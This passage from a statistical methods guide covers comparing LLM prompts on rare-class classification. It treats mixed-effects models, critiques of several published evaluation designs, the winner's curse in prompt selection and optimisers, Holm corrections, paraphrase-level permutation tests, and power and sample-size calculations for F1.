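If something affects all the answers in a run, the developer should draw run numbers instead of separate answers. Each redraw then uses the same 25 run numbers for every text, which keeps the effects shared within a run in the data. When each run has its own set of worked examples, this method treats the sets as a sample too. The interval will again be somewhat too wide. It will also be unreliable with only three or four sets, since redrawing them can't show how a new set would affect the results.

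The developer must choose the F1 target, either the average or the majority vote, before seeing the results, because the choice can change the lead a lot. In the version with 20 texts, B finds each uncertain positive in 65% of runs and A in 50%. A majority vote over 25 runs raises B's rate to about 94% and leaves A's at 50%, so B's lead grows from 4.9 points to about 15. In the version with three texts, voting leaves the lead at 4.9 points. A developer who computes both and reports the larger lead has had two chances to find a lead.

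### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates the average effect of each prompt (a fixed effect) along with the variation between texts (a random effect). Such models usually predict whether each answer is right. They can't produce F1 directly, because F1 is not an average over texts. The developer can instead model recall on the positives and the false-alarm rate on the negatives, then combine the two.

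For the positives, the model for text i under prompt j is:

log-odds of finding text i = a_j + u_i + v_ij

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1−p)), which can take any value, unlike p itself. Here a_j is the general level of prompt j, u_i shows how easy the text is under both prompts, and v_ij shows how well this text suits this prompt. The model assumes that the values of u and v come from normal distributions, and it estimates their spread from the data. A second model of the same form predicts false alarms among the negatives. The calculation then has four steps:

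1. Fit both models to all the answers.
2. Draw one plausible set of values for all the parameters from the fitted models.
3. Compute each prompt's average recall and false-alarm rate over the whole distribution of texts, and put them into the earlier formula that gives F1 from these two rates and the prevalence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and take the middle 95% of B's leads.

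In step 3, the developer must average over texts instead of setting u and v to zero. If the texts' log-odds have a standard deviation of 4 and the average recall is 0.60, setting u and v to zero would give a recall of about 0.74, which is the probability for a typical text.

The term v_ij matters just as much. Without it, the model assumes that switching from A to B shifts every text's log-odds by the same amount. Each extra run then counts as more evidence about that shift, so the standard error shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, which is the same mistake as treating runs as the sample.

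The normal distribution is also a doubtful assumption for a rare class. Prompt A always finds 20 positives and never finds 10, so those 30 texts have extreme log-odds that the data can't estimate precisely. It also never flags 420 of the 450 negatives. Software may fail to fit such data or may report that the texts don't vary at all. In a simulation with right-or-wrong answers, Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, saw the fitted variation between groups of questions come out as zero, which turned the model into an ordinary regression without any warning. With 50 positives, the bundle permutation test is therefore the safer choice for most developers.

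#### The NIST model and HiBayES

The mixed model in the NIST report describes accuracy, not F1. NIST applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks, so each question's difficulty could be estimated from 22 models' answers. A comparison of two prompts has answers from only two prompts for each text, so the gain in precision will probably be smaller. NIST says that analysts can check some of the model's extra assumptions against the data. The estimated difficulties can also reveal faults in the test set. On a set of hard science questions, for example, they were only weakly related to the question writers' own difficulty labels.

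*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, takes a Bayesian approach. It groups repeated answers by question, questions by topic, and topics by broader domain. The model pulls each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups (partial pooling), which makes the estimates more stable when a group has little data. The framework assumes that each answer is a separate success-or-failure trial, that the log-odds of success are a sum of effects, and that the analyst can state a prior distribution for each effect. The analyst must also check that the simulation used to fit the model has converged, for instance by confirming that four independent runs agree.

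The paper's worked examples with two language models use only one answer per question, and their equations have no term for individual questions. Using those equations to compare prompts with 25 answers per text would treat all the answers as independent.

The priors are also narrow. Several put 95% of their weight on a spread between groups of less than 0.2 on the log-odds scale, where a shift of 0.2 moves a probability from 0.50 to only 0.55. The paper had thousands of questions, which was enough data to override such priors, but fifty positives might not be enough. A prior this narrow for the variation between texts would also be a poor fit for a prompt that always finds some texts and never finds others.

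Luettgau and colleagues suggest calling two models equivalent when the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Small test sets make this rule easier to satisfy because their intervals are wide. In the section on confidence intervals, the set with eight positives had an interval from 0.32 to 0.81, which contains prompt A's interval of 0.51 to 0.74. The rule would call the two classifiers equivalent, even though eight positives provide very little evidence about whether they are.

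### Three published designs

#### TraceLLM: repeated runs and rank tests

*TraceLLM* repeated each experiment five times, or 25 times where the differences were small. It compared the scores with rank tests, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired settings and the Mann-Whitney test for independent ones. In one set of tests, Alturayeif and colleagues compared a prompt developed for one model with prompts written for each of seven other models. The model-specific prompts were significantly better for three of the seven. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, F2 rose from 0.56 to 0.61, and the p-value was 0.0000 to four decimals.

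The main dataset has 45 true links among 1,166 pairs of requirements and design elements, and 40% of the pairs went into the test set. The test set would then have about 18 true links, which fits the recall values in the paper. The better Gemini configuration had a recall of 0.67, or 12 of 18 links, and the other averaged 0.57, or about 10. A difference of two links out of 18 can't establish that one prompt is better for software projects in general.

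The runs also gave less information than their number suggests. The better Gemini configuration scored the same every time (standard deviation 0.00), so repeating it added no information. The 25 runs of a prompt with worked examples were five repetitions of each of five example sets. Since scores differ much more between sets than between repetitions, such runs are closer to five observations than to 25.

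A larger gain in the paper is more convincing but still uncertain. Choosing varied worked examples raised F2 from 0.58 to 0.68. It also raised recall from 0.62 to 0.82, which amounts to between three and four more links found. If the better method had found four links that the other missed, and missed none that the other found, an exact test on those links would give p = 0.125, whereas the paper's p-value was 0.000.

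The results do support the narrower claim that some prompts and example sets score higher than others on these particular links. The threats to validity that Alturayeif and colleagues list include changing model outputs, sensitivity to small changes in wording, and the limited range of software projects, but not the small number of true links in the test set.

#### RealGuard: three training runs against a fixed score

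In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to detect harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals. They trained each size three times with different random seeds and compared its mean F1 with the score of an existing model, GuardReasoner. They used a one-sample t-test, which checks whether the average of a few numbers differs from a fixed value. The gains were 1.21, 1.76 and 0.96 points, and all three remained significant after a correction for testing three sizes (p = 0.012).

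The paper explicitly assumes that the scores of the training runs are independent and normally distributed and that GuardReasoner's score is fixed. The result depends mostly on the normality assumption, which the t-test uses to extrapolate from three numbers. A sign test, which does not assume normality, could never give a p-value below 0.25 with three runs.

Treating GuardReasoner's score as fixed is reasonable for testing whether further training improved the released GuardReasoner models, because Liu and colleagues started their training from those models. The test can't show that their method beats GuardReasoner's in general, because GuardReasoner might also have scored differently with other random numbers. If its scores vary as much as those of the new models, the standard errors double and the corrected p-values rise to just under 0.05.

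The test also ignores item noise. The test sets contain 13,474 examples in total, so each model's mean F1 has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points by the delta method. For the largest model, the paper's interval for the gain is only 0.67 to 1.25 points. If the old and new models' scores are as strongly correlated as those of prompts A and B, this gain has a standard error of nearly 0.4 points. The gain is then about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the narrow interval suggests.

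#### Analysis of variance on F1 scores

In *Impacts of Prompt Perturbation on Reducing Bias and Hallucination*, Yousefi, Shahi and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 40 questions from each of three reasoning tasks. They asked GPT-4 to reword every question three times and ran all versions at temperature 0. They then applied an analysis of variance (ANOVA) to the F1 scores. An ANOVA compares the variation between groups, here the models, with the variation within each group.

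ANOVA assumes that the leftover variation is normally distributed and equally large in each group. Yousefi and colleagues tested both assumptions and found no violation, but such tests rarely detect violations in small datasets. Their dataset was also smaller than the reported 36 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent pieces of information about the noise) would imply. The paper's p-values match 9 degrees of freedom, the number given by 16 F1 scores, one for each of the four models on each of the four versions of the questions.

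The ANOVA therefore measures noise by how much F1 varies between wordings of the same 40 questions. Its significant results support the claim that the models differ on these questions across wordings. On the task with coloured objects, F1 ranged from 12% to 98%, so the choice of test would not change the conclusion. Closer comparisons, such as 76.5% against 78.3% on the sports task, also depend on which 40 questions the researchers drew, and they advise caution in generalising from 40 samples. A permutation test that swaps two models' answers to a question and all its rewordings together would have included the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

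### Newer tools

The *evalci* library covers several of these steps, but only for scores that are averages over items. Its results table has a column for repeated answers to the same item, and one of its functions redraws each item together with all its answers, as recommended above. Its permutation test randomly flips the sign of each item's difference. If the developer averages each text's answers over the runs, flipping signs is equivalent to swapping bundles, and the test works for recall among the positives or the false-alarm rate among the negatives. The paper does not mention F1, but a developer could test it approximately by using the per-item influence values from the earlier section as scores.

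Mandujano Reyes extends the paired comparison to more than two models. The method splits each score into an effect of the model, an effect of the question and leftover noise, and first tests whether any models differ. With two models, it gives the same result as a paired t-test. In an example with six models and 1,497 shared questions, the p-value was 0.0005 when the analysis included the question effect and 0.013 when it did not.

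In that study, Mandujano Reyes at first mistakenly left out a random effect for the questions themselves and included one only for their subject. The standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157, and it fell to 0.0130 when the question effect was added. Leaving out the question effect had lost almost all the benefit of testing the models on the same questions. The method uses one score per question and model, so repeated runs would have to be averaged first, and it doesn't handle F1 directly.

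For researchers who can do only a few runs, Du proposes a strict rule. They train the old and new versions with the same random numbers, compute the difference for each pair of runs, and claim an improvement only if the bootstrap interval for the average difference lies above zero and a test that randomly flips the signs of the differences gives p below 0.05. With three pairs of runs, the rule rejected every gain in the study, including the news classifier's 1.03-point gain mentioned earlier, for which an ordinary t-test gave p = 0.003.

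With three pairs, the rule that Du describes as conservative can't accept any gain, because the smallest possible p-value of the sign-flip test is 0.25, even for a gain of 50 points. At least six pairs are necessary, since five give a minimum of 0.0625. Du says the rule can detect moderate effects with five or more. The check for false positives was uninformative because both versions were identical and used the same random numbers, so every difference was exactly zero.

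Because the rule needs only one score per run, it would work with F1 as well as accuracy, but it also leaves out item noise.

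## Picking the best of many prompts

The tests described so far assume that the developer compared only prompts A and B. Often B is the highest-scoring of ten drafts, and picking the highest score produces an apparent gain even when all the drafts are equally good.

### How selection produces a gain

If ten prompts all behave exactly like prompt A, their scores after one run each differ only by run noise, which has a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores on average 5.7 points above the group (1.54 × 3.7). That is more than B's 4.9-point lead over A. The winner leads the group average by at least 4.9 points in about 62% of attempts.

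| Equally good prompts | Average lead of the winner, 1 run each | Average lead of the winner, 5 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 4.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 5.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 8.3 points | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 9.3 points | 4.1 points |

If the developer reruns the best of the ten prompts, its F1 falls on average from 0.689 to 0.632, because the luck that made it win does not repeat. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect, also known as the winner's curse, in decision analysis.

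*Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) lists four things that determine the size of this effect: the number of candidates, the sample size, the correlation between the candidates' scores, and how far the best candidate is ahead of the rest. Correlation reduces the effect because an easy test set raises every prompt's score and so does not influence the choice. For prompts as closely related as A and B, with a correlation of 0.58 and a standard error of 5.8 points each, the part of the error that differs between prompts is 5.8 × √(1 − 0.58), or about 3.8 points. The table therefore holds roughly for them too. A clear leader also reduces the effect, because it can win without much luck. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation results confirms that the effect shrinks as the true values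 move apart.

Selection can inflate a gain even with one candidate, if the developer keeps a rewrite only when it scores higher. Suppose a rewrite is truly 5.2 points worse than A, and the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.2 points. The rewrite still scores higher in 16% of attempts, and in those attempts it appears 2.7 points better on average.

### Automatic prompt optimisers

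Automatic optimisers repeat this selection many times. GEPA, for example, has a language model rewrite a prompt after reading its failures, and returns the candidate with the best score on a validation set that it uses throughout the search. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, gave GEPA only 16 validation items and scored the prompts it returned on 600 other items. The gains are in points of accuracy:

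| Task | Gain on the 16 validation items | Gain on 600 new items |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions by type (TREC) | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation items, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA examined far fewer candidates in those runs because each one took more computation to score, but the overstatement stayed small when Hu and Tang extended the search.

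The real improvement on TREC shows that searching can be worthwhile, but a developer who already has a decent prompt has less to gain. When Hu and Tang started GEPA from its own best program, the reported gains with 16 items were 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

They also studied simpler loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps any version that scores higher. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the setting. After 11 to 20 rounds, selection had inflated the current prompt's score by 13.6 points with 16 items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Of those sizes, 64 is the closest to fifty positive cases.

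### A new run and a held-out set

The remedy that needs the fewest requests is to run the winning prompt again on the same texts, which takes 500 requests in the running example. The developer should report only the new run, because averaging it with the old one keeps half of the boost that luck gave the old score.

Rerunning prompts on the same texts does not remove the luck that comes from those texts. Suppose ten equally good prompts differ on individual texts as much as A and B do in the earlier version where three texts produce the whole gain. Each score then contains about 1.7 points of this luck, and the best of the ten would still beat the group's average by about 2.6 points after any number of runs.

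Removing that luck takes a held-out set, meaning labelled texts that nobody used to write or choose the prompts. The developer runs A and the winner on it and applies one of the paired tests from the earlier sections, which is valid because there is now only one comparison. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend dividing the labelled texts into three parts:

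1. Explore: use 10% to 20% of the texts to read errors and revise prompts freely.
2. Select: fix the list of candidates, score them all on another 40% to 60%, and pick the best.
3. Evaluate: score the winner on the remaining 20% to 30% and report that score.

The held-out set can be used only once. If the winning prompt scores lower than hoped and the developer then tries the runner-up on the same texts, those texts have become part of the selection.

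A held-out score is unbiased but can be imprecise. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 selection items, scoring the first and current prompts on 64 unused items removed the average bias of the reported gain, but the typical error was still 5.7 points, down from 15.5. Held-out scoring also doesn't help find a better prompt. When their loops chose a candidate on half of the selection items and kept it only if it also won on the other half, the final prompts were no better than those from loops that kept every apparent improvement.

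### Correcting for the number of tests

A developer without spare texts can run all the comparisons on one test set and make the significance test stricter. If ten rewrites are all exactly as good as A, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is about 40% when the tests are independent, and somewhat lower when all ten are compared with the same run of A. Testing only the winner doesn't avoid this problem, because it was picked for its unusually high score. Hu and Tang point out that the usual guarantee of McNemar's test holds for one fixed candidate on fresh items, but not when the best candidate is picked first.

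The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection against any false positive, however the tests are correlated. It works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, m.
3. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/(m−1), then 0.05/(m−2), and so on.
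4. Stop at the first failure. That result and all the later ones are not significant.

The table applies both to five rewrites, each compared with prompt A:

| Rewrite | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Significant? | Holm limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | No | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.010 | No | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.010 | No | 0.025 | No |
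| 5 | 0.040 | 0.010 | No | 0.050 | No |

Without a correction, all five would be significant. Rewrite 5's p-value is below its own Holm limit, but it fails because the procedure stopped at rewrite 4. The number of tests must include every prompt the developer scored on these texts, even drafts left out of the paper.

Correcting for multiple comparisons lowers the chance of detecting a real gain. If the standard error of the lead is 5.1 points, a single planned comparison needs a lead of about 10 points to be significant, and the best of ten rewrites needs about 14. With ten rewrites, the first p-value limit is 0.005, which an exact test can reach only if at least nine texts are discordant. The correction does not reduce the inflation in the winner's score.

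### Repeating the selection on resampled texts

The bootstrap can estimate the inflation if it repeats the selection step as well as the scoring. Tsamardinos and colleagues developed the method for trained classifiers, and it needs only the answers that the developer has already collected:

1. Draw 500 texts with replacement, using the same texts for every prompt.
2. Compute each prompt's F1 on the drawn texts and pick the best prompt.
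3. Score that prompt on the texts that were not drawn.
4. Repeat several hundred times and average the scores from step 3.

The result estimates how well "the best of these ten prompts" does on new texts. The estimate is slightly too low, because each redraw contains only about 63% of the different texts, which makes the choice of prompt less reliable. Each redraw leaves out only about 18 positives, so the developer should pool the counts across redraws, as with cross-validation folds.

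Repeatedly splitting the test set works in a similar way. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined 138 different prompts that an optimiser had tried for detecting toxic text in several languages, to see whether it had discarded a better prompt than the one it returned. On the test data, the best candidate beat the returned prompt by 0.021 in balanced accuracy on the group of texts where the model did worst. When the candidate was chosen on one half of the test set and scored on the other, the lead averaged −0.001 across 200 splits. No candidate's lead was significant after Holm's correction.

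Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, found that how results are reported can change the conclusion about whether tuning helps. They tuned 11 models by random search on mathematics questions, with four budgets for each model. The winning candidate's score was on average 3.1 points above their reference value, and in 23 of 44 cases relying on it led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning beat the default prompt. Some of that gap is not luck, however, because the reference is a weighted average over all the candidates that the search kept, and the weights hardly differ. A prompt with an accuracy of 0.40 gets only about 10% more weight than one with 0.30. The reference is therefore close to the average candidate's score, and the best candidate may really be better.

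Resampling does not correct for selection that happened before it. If the developer wrote the ten prompts by reading errors on these same 500 texts, every resample contains texts used to write the prompts, and the estimate stays too high. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by tuning prompts on one set of texts and reporting scores on another.

### Dividing 50 positives

All these remedies are harder with only 50 positive cases. The three-way split that Fang and colleagues recommend would leave 5 to 10 positives for exploring, 20 to 30 for selecting and 10 to 15 for the final score. With 12 positives, the F1 score of a prompt like A has a standard error of about 12 points.

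Splitting the positives also makes the developer less likely to choose the best prompt. If one of ten prompts is truly 5 points better than the other nine, it scores highest in about 46% of attempts when the developer chooses with all 50 positives, and in about 33% with 25. On the other 25 positives, the chosen prompt's lead over A has a standard error of about 7.2 points, so the lead must reach about 14 points to be significant.

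For the best of ten prompts, Holm's correction on all 50 positives requires a difference of about 14 points, the same as the held-out test. For the best of 100, the correction requires about 18 points, while the held-out test still requires about 14. With a handful of candidates, it therefore makes sense to use all 50 positives with a correction, and to report the resampled score beside the winner's own. After an automatic search, only a held-out set provides convincing evidence, which usually means labelling more texts. Drafting the prompts on other texts, even unlabelled ones, leaves the 50 positives for choosing among them.

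### A better idea or a better wording

If prompt B adds a definition of the positive class to prompt A, a test of A against B can show whether this wording of the definition helps, but not whether adding a definition helps in general. Another phrasing of the same definition might have scored lower than A.

To test the idea, the developer has to treat the wording as a sample, just as the texts are. That means writing several paraphrases of the prompt without the definition and several with it, then running them all on the same texts.

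Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show what goes wrong when the test ignores this. They asked language models to play shoppers with different ages, jobs and incomes, and to say whether they would buy a product after reading a message about it. They then split 50 paraphrases of one message about sneakers into two halves and compared the halves, so any significant difference was a false positive. With 50 shoppers, five paraphrases per side and five repeats, the sign test gave a false positive in 35% to 71% of trials for nine of the ten models. The tenth model always answered yes. The Wilcoxon test also did badly.

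Both tests assume that the shoppers' preferences are independent, but an attractive phrasing moves many shoppers in the same direction. The tests therefore treat fifty shoppers who react to the same lucky phrase as fifty pieces of evidence, when they are closer to one. Adding shoppers makes the error worse. In text classification, the texts take the place of the shoppers. McNemar's test and the text-by-text permutation test are correct for comparing two fixed prompts, but they would have the same problem if the developer used them to compare two ideas.

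Helm and Priebe's permutation test uses the paraphrase as its unit. To adapt it to F1, the developer pairs each paraphrase of A with a paraphrase of B, computes B's lead for each pair and averages the leads. The test then works like the one for two fixed prompts, except that each coin toss flips the sign of one pair's lead instead of swapping the answers to one text.

Suppose six pairs give leads of 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and −1 points, an average of 4. Of the 64 possible sign patterns, four give an average at least 4 points from zero, so the p-value is 0.063. In Helm and Priebe's check, this kind of test gave false positives in only 2% to 7% of trials for the same nine models.

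As printed, their statistical model doesn't explain why the sign test fails, because it gives matching paraphrases of the two messages the same shift, which would cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The test fails only if the shifts on each side are separate, as in the sneaker data, where the paraphrases in the two halves were unrelated. This suggests that if the developer rewords the whole prompt six times and adds the definition to a copy of each version, much of the effect of the rewording will cancel within each pair.

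This test needs at least six pairs to reach the 0.05 level, just as McNemar's test needs at least six discordant items. Helm and Priebe nevertheless report significant results with five paraphrases, which is impossible if all 32 sign patterns are counted exactly. They probably got those results by approximating the p-value with random flips.

They advise spending requests on more paraphrases before more repeats. With an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, 20 paraphrases with five repeats detected a difference between sneakers and boots in 67% of trials, while five paraphrases with 20 repeats, which used the same number of requests, detected it in 16%. The limit on five pairs explains some of that gap, but the advice is sound because repeating a prompt doesn't show how another wording would have performed. More paraphrases don't add positive cases, though, so a significant result still applies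 to the idea only on these 500 texts.

*Compared to What?* (2026) uses a related control. It tests whether a targeted change to a prompt alters the model's outputs more than baseline changes do, so that the model's ordinary sensitivity to prompt changes does not count as an effect of the targeted change.

### How much wording matters

Whether all this is worth doing depends on how much scores vary with wording, and two studies seem to disagree about that. Messing (2026) finds that wording matters little in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three judge models rated whether 141 responses from other models were safe, using five wordings of the instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and wording for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test without judges, all the terms involving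 wording together accounted for 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models label texts for 37 social-science tasks, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached with human labels. Even the strongest models led to wrong conclusions in about 31% of cases, and the smallest in about half.

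Messing's figure is a share of the variance of an average, while Baumann and colleagues count yes-or-no conclusions, which a few changed labels can reverse when a p-value is near 0.05. Their 31% also includes mistakes that a model makes under every wording, so it does not isolate the effect of changing the prompt. In their own regression, whether the prompt included worked examples accounted for 0.1% of the explained variance, and its level of detail for 0.01%. However, that regression has no term for paraphrases, and it holds the labelling F1 constant, so any gain from a better prompt shows up as an effect of F1.

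Messing's small share needs care because the analysis found another 12.4% of the variance in combinations of wording and judge. This means that a rewording may make one judge stricter and another more lenient. Messing's percentages are for averages over five wordings and three judges, which partly cancel such effects. A developer uses one model and one wording, so the effects don't cancel. A rough calculation from Messing's shares suggests that the combination of wording and judge would then make up 40% to 50% of the variance, more than the choice of judge.

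The result also depends on which wordings count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt, which did not ask for a letter as the answer and so led to many cut-off responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of the prompt terms from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion is reasonable for studying paraphrases, but real prompt comparisons often include prompts that differ in this way.

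Neither study measures how many points of F1 a paraphrase is worth when positives are rare. A developer can find out by running five paraphrases of prompt A on the same texts, taking the variance of the five scores and subtracting the variance from run noise. If the scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, the wording would account for √(5² − 3.7²), or 3.4 points, nearly as much as run noise. (An estimate from five scores is rough.)

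According to both studies, freedom to choose among configurations is dangerous. Baumann and colleagues found that, of the hypotheses with no significant effect under human labels, 94.4% had one under at least one combination of model and prompt. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. They recommend fixing the configurations in advance and reporting the results of all of them. Messing estimates how much a company could gain on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes, by entering 27 equally good versions of a model and publishing only the highest-scoring one. If one judge model with one prompt replaced the voters, the gain would be 56 rating points. Averaging over three judge models and five prompt wordings would reduce it to 32.

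## How many positive cases and runs a study needs

Prompt B's lead of 4.9 points has a standard error of 5.1, so the running example doesn't have enough data to tell whether B is better. Before collecting more, the developer should work out how much they need.

### Power and the smallest detectable gain

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 0.05 significance level. A lead is significant at that level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured leads scatter around the true gain, and 80% of them land above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The true gain must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error of the lead can be at most the true gain divided by 2.8.

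If B's true gain is 4.9 points, the standard error has to fall to 1.74 points, about a third of its present size. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, the developer needs 8.7 times as much data, or about 440 positives in 4,400 texts.

| Positives | Texts | Standard error of the lead | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power | Power if the true gain is 4.9 points |
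|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 5.1 points | 14.4 points | 16% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.6 points | 10.2 points | 27% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 2.6 points | 7.2 points | 47% |
| 440 | 4,400 | 1.7 points | 4.9 points | 80% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.2 points | 3.2 points | 99% |

For prompts that disagree as often as A and B, the number of positives needed is about 10,400 divided by the square of the gain in points. A study needs about 100 positives to detect a gain of 10 points and about 1,160 to detect a gain of 3 points. If B is the best of ten rewrites and the developer applies the Bonferroni correction, the number needed rises from 440 to about 740.

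Low power also exaggerates the differences that do reach significance. With 500 texts, a lead must be about 10 points to be significant, so if B's true gain is 4.9 points, any significant lead for B will be at least about twice the true gain. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn about this exaggeration in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* and advise against computing power from the experiment's own outcome. The figure of 440 positives was computed that way, from an observed lead that may be mostly luck. It is better to start from the smallest gain that would justify switching prompts.

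### Adapting the formula for accuracy

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare the accuracy of two models on the same questions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and ω² is the variance across questions in the true difference between the models. σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' run variances, and K_A and K_B are their numbers of runs. With ω² at 1/9 and no run noise, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and a run variance of 1/6 for each model, increasing the runs from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

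For F1, the developer replaces the right-or-wrong scores with the per-item scores built from influence values. In the running example, the variance of the per-item differences (500 times the squared standard error of the F1 difference) is 1.325, and the formula gives 7.85 × 1.325 / 0.0488², or about 4,400 texts. The variance and the difference must come from the same measure. Combining the F1 difference with the variance of the accuracy difference, 0.044, would give only 145 texts.

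Standard calculators can also give the wrong sample size. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30 between their answers. This comparison needs 1,028 questions. Three common tools, including G\*Power, are designed for separate test sets and return 736 questions per model. Multiplying 736 by 1 minus the correlation, a common adjustment for paired data, gives 515, about half the number needed.

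Simulation avoids these formulas and works for any test. Card and colleagues describe a general procedure, which for F1 looks like this:

1. Write down the assumed share of texts in each cell of the paired table: both prompts say "positive", only A does, only B does, or neither does, for positives and negatives separately.
2. Draw a test set of the planned size from these shares.
3. Apply the planned test, such as the permutation test, and note the p-value.
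4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. The power is the share of test sets with a p-value of at most 0.05 and a lead in the assumed direction.

The number of positives a study needs depends on the assumed disagreement between the prompts as well as the assumed gain. If A and B disagreed on twice as many texts with the same net gain, the study would need about twice as many positives. An earlier sample from the same source gives a good estimate of the disagreement. On the question-answering benchmark SQuAD 2.0, Card and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between how often two models agreed on the validation data and how often they agreed on the test data.

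### How often comparisons have enough power

Card and colleagues also estimated the power of published comparisons on SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE, a set of language-processing tasks. On three GLUE tasks, the typical reported improvement was much smaller than the smallest detectable one. For example, on MRPC, which has 1,725 test items, the smallest detectable improvement was 1.62 points, but the average reported improvement was 0.63 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the reported improvements had adequate power.

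Newer benchmarks are larger, but the models on them are also closer together. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons between open models on four tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. For 11 of them, the test set was too small to give 80% power for a gap of the size observed. This was true of all seven comparisons with gaps of at most 2 points and none of the 23 with gaps above 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, the test set was too small for 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten, and for 6 after Kotawala allowed for questions grouped by subject. Kotawala acknowledges that these counts amount to a stricter significance test (2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96) because they use the observed gaps. They don't show that the rankings are wrong.

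A study needs more prompts when the outcome it measures is rare. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight safety test suites to detect a halving of a model's rate of unsafe answers. For a drop from 1% to 0.5%, power ranged from 15% with 250 prompts to 59% with 2,100. Reaching 80% power with a two-sided test takes about 4,670 prompts per model. Even then, one model would give only about 47 unsafe answers and the other 23, so here too the number of rare cases limits the comparison.

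### More runs or more texts

If all the disagreement between A and B came from run noise, nine runs per prompt would cut the variance of the lead by a factor of nine, just as nine times as many positives would. Each plan takes about 9,000 requests, but repeating the runs avoids labelling about 4,000 more texts.

Adding runs does not reduce the part of the variance that comes from the texts. In the earlier version of the example where three texts produce B's whole gain, B's lead has a run variance of 26.6 squared points with one run per prompt, and an item variance, which comes from the texts, of 5.7. Even with unlimited runs on the 500 texts, the standard error would be 2.4 points and the smallest detectable gain 6.7 points. The next table shows what it takes to detect a gain of 4.9 points with 80% power in that version. The last column assumes that labelling one text costs as much as ten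 requests.

| Runs per prompt | Texts to label | Positives among them | Requests | Total cost, in requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,300 | 530 | 10,600 | 64,000 |
| 2 | 3,100 | 310 | 12,500 | 44,000 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 180 | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 140 | 28,000 | 41,000 |
| 25 | 1,100 | 110 | 56,000 | 67,000 |
| Unlimited | 940 | 94 | – | – |

Five runs are cheapest here. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the best number of runs when estimating a single score:

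best number of runs = √( (run variance / item variance) × (cost of a labelled text / cost of one run on it) )

The formula also works for one prompt's lead over another if one run means one request for each prompt. In the example it gives √(4.7 × 5), or 4.8 runs. The exact number matters little, because the total cost changes slowly around the optimum. If labels were free, a single run on as many texts as possible would be best.

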